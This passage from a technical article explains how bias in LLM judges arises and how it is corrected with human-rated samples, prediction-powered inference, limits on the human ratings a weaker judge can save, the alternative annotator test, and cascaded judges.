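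Their measure compares how often two judges pick the same student. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is a fifth higher, or 20%. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage for the two judges, each with its own student. These are the averages over two sets of questions:

| Judges and data sources | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
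| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score of 23.6% would result if each judge gave its own student about 62% of wins and the other judge gave that student 38%. Both pairs with a large effect include Gemini, so GPT-4o and Llama may favor similar responses. The effect grew with the share of training data that came from the judge.

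Li and colleagues count a judge trained on another model's output as related to that model. They didn't test Prometheus, but it was trained on GPT-4's text and grades, so it may favour chatbots that were also trained on GPT-4's output. Prometheus 2's scores agree with GPT-4's only slightly more than with Claude's, which suggests that any such bias is modest. However, a bias of 0.2 was enough to reverse the ranking in the example above.

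### Correcting the judge with a human sample

A bias towards one model shows up when people score a random sample of that model's responses. If the judge scores $N$ responses and people also score $n$ of the same kind, the corrected average is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - m_i)$$

The first term is the judge's average, and the second is the average amount by which people score above the judge. In the example, the judge's average for the second model is 3.7. People's scores on the sample would be about 0.2 lower than the judge's, which brings the average back to about 3.5. On average, the correction removes any judge's bias, provided the researcher draws the sample at random and computes a separate correction for each model.

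Statisticians now call this prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Chaganty and colleagues had already proposed an equivalent method for measures such as ROUGE.

The simple version can be less precise than using the human scores alone. If the judge's scores and the human scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the differences $h_i - m_i$ have variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. This exceeds $\sigma^2$, the variance of the human scores, when $\rho$ is below 0.5. The larger Prometheus 2 model had a correlation of only 0.472 on BiGGen Bench.

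The remedy is to give the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \bar h_n + \lambda(\bar m_N - \bar m_n)$$

where $\bar h_n$ and $\bar m_n$ are the averages on the sample and $\bar m_N$ is the judge's average on the large set. If the sample happens to contain unusually good responses, the judge's average on it will be too high as well, and the formula adjusts people's average downwards. When $N$ is very large, $\bar m_N$ hardly varies, so the variance is

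$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_\lambda) = \frac{\sigma_h^2 - 2\lambda\,\sigma_{hm} + \lambda^2\sigma_m^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_{hm}$ is the covariance of the two sets of scores. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives $\lambda = \sigma_{hm}/\sigma_m^2$. Putting this back and using $\rho = \sigma_{hm}/(\sigma_h\sigma_m)$ leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_h^2(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

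The mean of $n$ human scores alone has a variance of $\sigma_h^2/n$. Adding the judge's scores reduces the number of human ratings needed for the same precision by a fraction $\rho^2$.

### How many human ratings a judge saves

| Judge and source of the correlation | $\rho$ | Share saved | Ratings needed instead of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prometheus 13B, FLASK | 0.449 | 20% | 798 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B, FLASK | 0.555 | 31% | 692 |
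| GPT-4-1106, FLASK | 0.679 | 46% | 539 |
| Prometheus 13B, 45-item study | 0.897 | 80% | 195 |

The first and last rows are for the same judge. Someone who planned a study assuming a correlation of 0.897 would collect only about a quarter of the human ratings needed if the actual correlation was 0.449. The formula requires the correlation on the responses being averaged, so for one model's average, it must be calculated on that model's responses alone. A correlation pooled over several models, or calculated on responses specially written to be good or bad, is usually too high.

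When two models answer the same prompts, the relevant correlation for comparing them is between the difference in their human ratings and the difference in their judge scores on each prompt. This is close to a within-prompt correlation. In Landesberg's data, the pooled correlation of 0.47 would imply a saving of 22%, but the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 implies only 7%.

The saving is smaller unless the judge scores many more responses than people do. If the judge scores $N$ responses beyond the $n$ that people score, the saving is $\rho^2/(1+n/N)$. With $N = 10n$, using Prometheus 2 8x7B would save 28% instead of 31%.

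Noise in the human ratings also limits how many of them can be saved. Chaganty and colleagues show that even a perfect measure can save only a share of the ratings equal to the share of their variance that isn't rater noise (their reliability). In their data on the overall quality of summaries, half the variance was noise, so a perfect measure would save half the ratings. The measures they had in 2018 saved only 7% to 13%. Counting the edits people made to get a summary to an acceptable standard produced much less noise than asking them for a score.

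In the two-model example, the judge picks the wrong winner when used alone, but it greatly reduces the number of human ratings needed. Within each model, its scores have a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings. Picking the better model 95% of the time would take about 540 human ratings per model without the judge and about 110 with it.

Researchers can also use the judge's scores to choose which responses people rate. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted responses into ten bins by judge score, collected human ratings from each bin in proportion to its size, and averaged the ratings, weighting each bin by its size. Adding the best fixed correction of the kind described above reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the bins had already used most of the judge's information. Binning also doesn't require estimating a correction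 weight. Collecting more ratings from bins that looked uncertain sometimes improved the estimates and sometimes made them worse.

Liu and colleagues also found that a more accurate average for each model didn't always lead to a better choice of the best model, because a ranking depends on the errors in the differences between models' scores. Rankings can remain uncertain even after correction. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), with correct labels for 5% of the questions in a set of hard science problems, corrected rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.77 with the true ranking, but the interval ran from 0.45 to 0.89.

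Several variants of the method address particular problems. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the method with an older approach for yes-or-no verdicts that estimates how often the judge errs in each direction and uses those error rates to estimate the true rate. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) examines filtering the judge's verdicts. GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset, and the researchers trained a classifier to predict which verdicts would match the human vote. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers studies that choose the next pair of models to compare based on earlier votes, which breaks the assumption of a fixed random sample.

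### A limit for judges weaker than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can save at most half the human ratings. Their main theorem assumes that the true score and the judge's score are both yes or no, that people label a random sample, and that the judge agrees with the true scores at least 50% of the time but no more than the model's success rate. It covers every method that is right on average and uses only the scores, not the text of the prompts.

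Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge grades 880 of those 1,000 answers correctly and 120 incorrectly. If the judge catches 80 of the model's 100 wrong answers, it misses 20, so its other 100 mistakes are right answers it marked wrong. Only 80 of the 180 answers it marked wrong were actually wrong. Whenever a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, at least half of the answers it marks wrong are right.

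Let $f$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $g$ the share the judge marks wrong, $\pi$ the share of those marks that are deserved, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that the judge catches. The squared correlation is

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\pi - f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{c-g}{1-g}$$

If the correlation is positive, the first fraction is at most $\pi$, which is at most one half, and the second is at most 1, so $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half. In the example, $\rho^2$ is $0.38 \times 0.76 = 0.29$, so a judge with 88% agreement saves only 29% of the ratings.

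Agreement is an equally poor guide to bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement could still put a model's success rate ten points too high or too low, so two models would have to differ by more than 20 points for their order to be reliable. The bias can also grow as models improve. If a judge grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and every model gets right whatever the judge gets right, then the judge marks any further correct answers wrong and ranks the models in exactly reverse order. In a realistic test, Llama 3 70B correctly answered 79% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but still ranked the ten best models badly out of order.

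On both MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible savings stayed below half, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers increased the savings slightly. The researchers prove a similar limit for probability answers, but only for the correction method above.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to scores from 1 to 5, because a model then has no success rate to compare with the judge's agreement. The $\rho^2$ rule still applies. Under it, a judge's scores must have a correlation of 0.71 with human scores to save half the human ratings, and neither Prometheus 2 nor GPT-4-1106 reached that on FLASK. Larger savings are possible when grading is easier than answering. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the theorem's limit on savings rises from half the ratings to three quarters. A small judge could be that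 accurate if it is given a good reference answer.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Researchers who want to stop collecting human ratings altogether need different evidence. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a judge represents a group of raters at least as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 responses.

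The researcher leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether that rater or the judge scores closer to the remaining raters. Suppose three raters score a response 3, 4 and 4, and the judge gives it a 4. When the first rater is left out, the judge is closer, because the other two both gave a 4. When the second is left out, that rater and the judge tie because both gave a 4, and the tie counts in favour of both.

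Let $w_j$ be the share of responses on which the judge does at least as well as rater $j$, and $v_j$ the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats the rater if the data show, with statistical significance, that

$$w_j > v_j - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for running several tests, the judge passes if it beats at least half the raters.

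At least one of the six general-purpose models tested passed on nine of the ten datasets with some form of prompting, but none passed on MT-Bench. On SummEval, no model passed without examples in the prompt. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed when given four graded examples, probably because the examples brought their range of scores closer to the experts'.

Passing is a weaker result than it may seem. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a judge can do nearly 20 percentage points worse than an expert and still count as beating that expert, given enough data. A judge can also be close to the other raters without ranking responses well. On SummEval, Mistral 7B's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o's, but Mistral did at least as well as a random expert on 62% of items, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the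 uneven spread of scores. The test also combines responses from all models, so a judge could pass while favouring one of them.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to studies where different people rate different responses, as in FLASK. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each response and replaces one with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement within these mixed groups is not meaningfully lower than within all-human groups. About 100 responses are often enough. Models passed in about half the cases tested.

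### Modelling the gap and passing on doubtful cases

The human-sample correction fixes a model's average but leaves individual scores unchanged. The statistical model that Maia Polo and colleagues used to find Prometheus 2's differences from people over length and formatting can also adjust single scores. They run the judge many times on a response to estimate the probability of each score, and convert these probabilities into one number, $Z_{\text{judge}}$. They then estimate how people would score it:

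$$P(\text{human score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Z_{\text{human}} - \alpha_k)}}, \qquad Z_{\text{human}} = \frac{Z_{\text{judge}} - \gamma^{\top}X}{\beta}$$

The researcher uses a small set of human ratings to estimate the cut-offs $\alpha_k$, the scale $\beta$ and the effects $\gamma$ of any features $X$, such as length. With 20 to 320 human ratings and no features, the adjusted scores predicted people's ratings better than the raw scores did, on average over six judges including Prometheus 2.

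If a judge's bias towards a model comes entirely from the length of its responses, this method could correct it for a new model that nobody has rated yet, which the human-sample correction can't do. But if the statistical model leaves out the real cause, the bias remains, so a sample of human ratings for each model is safer when the ranking matters.

Huang and colleagues combine a small judge with a large one. Their method, CascadedEval, sends the half of cases where the small judge is least confident to GPT-4-1106. It estimates confidence from how strongly the small judge's probabilities favour particular words as it writes, compared with the same measure for its base model. The figures are average accuracy over four sets of response pairs.

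| Small judge | Alone | With GPT-4 on half the cases | GPT-4 on all cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeLM 7B | 69.7% | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| Auto-J 13B | 69.1% | 77.2% | 78.9% |

Sending a random half of JudgeLM's cases to GPT-4 would give about 74.3%, so choosing which cases to send by confidence adds about three points. GPT-4 also supplied the reference verdicts for one of the four sets, which favours any method that uses GPT-4's verdicts.

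The cascade halves the cost of using GPT-4, but it can distort a ranking. If JudgeLM is less confident about one model's answers than another's, GPT-4 will grade more of that model's answers, and the two models will be graded by different mixtures of judges. Dorner and colleagues raise the same concern about judges that abstain when unsure. Huang and colleagues suggest sending the doubtful cases to people instead, but because those cases aren't chosen at random, their ratings couldn't replace the random sample needed to correct each model's average.
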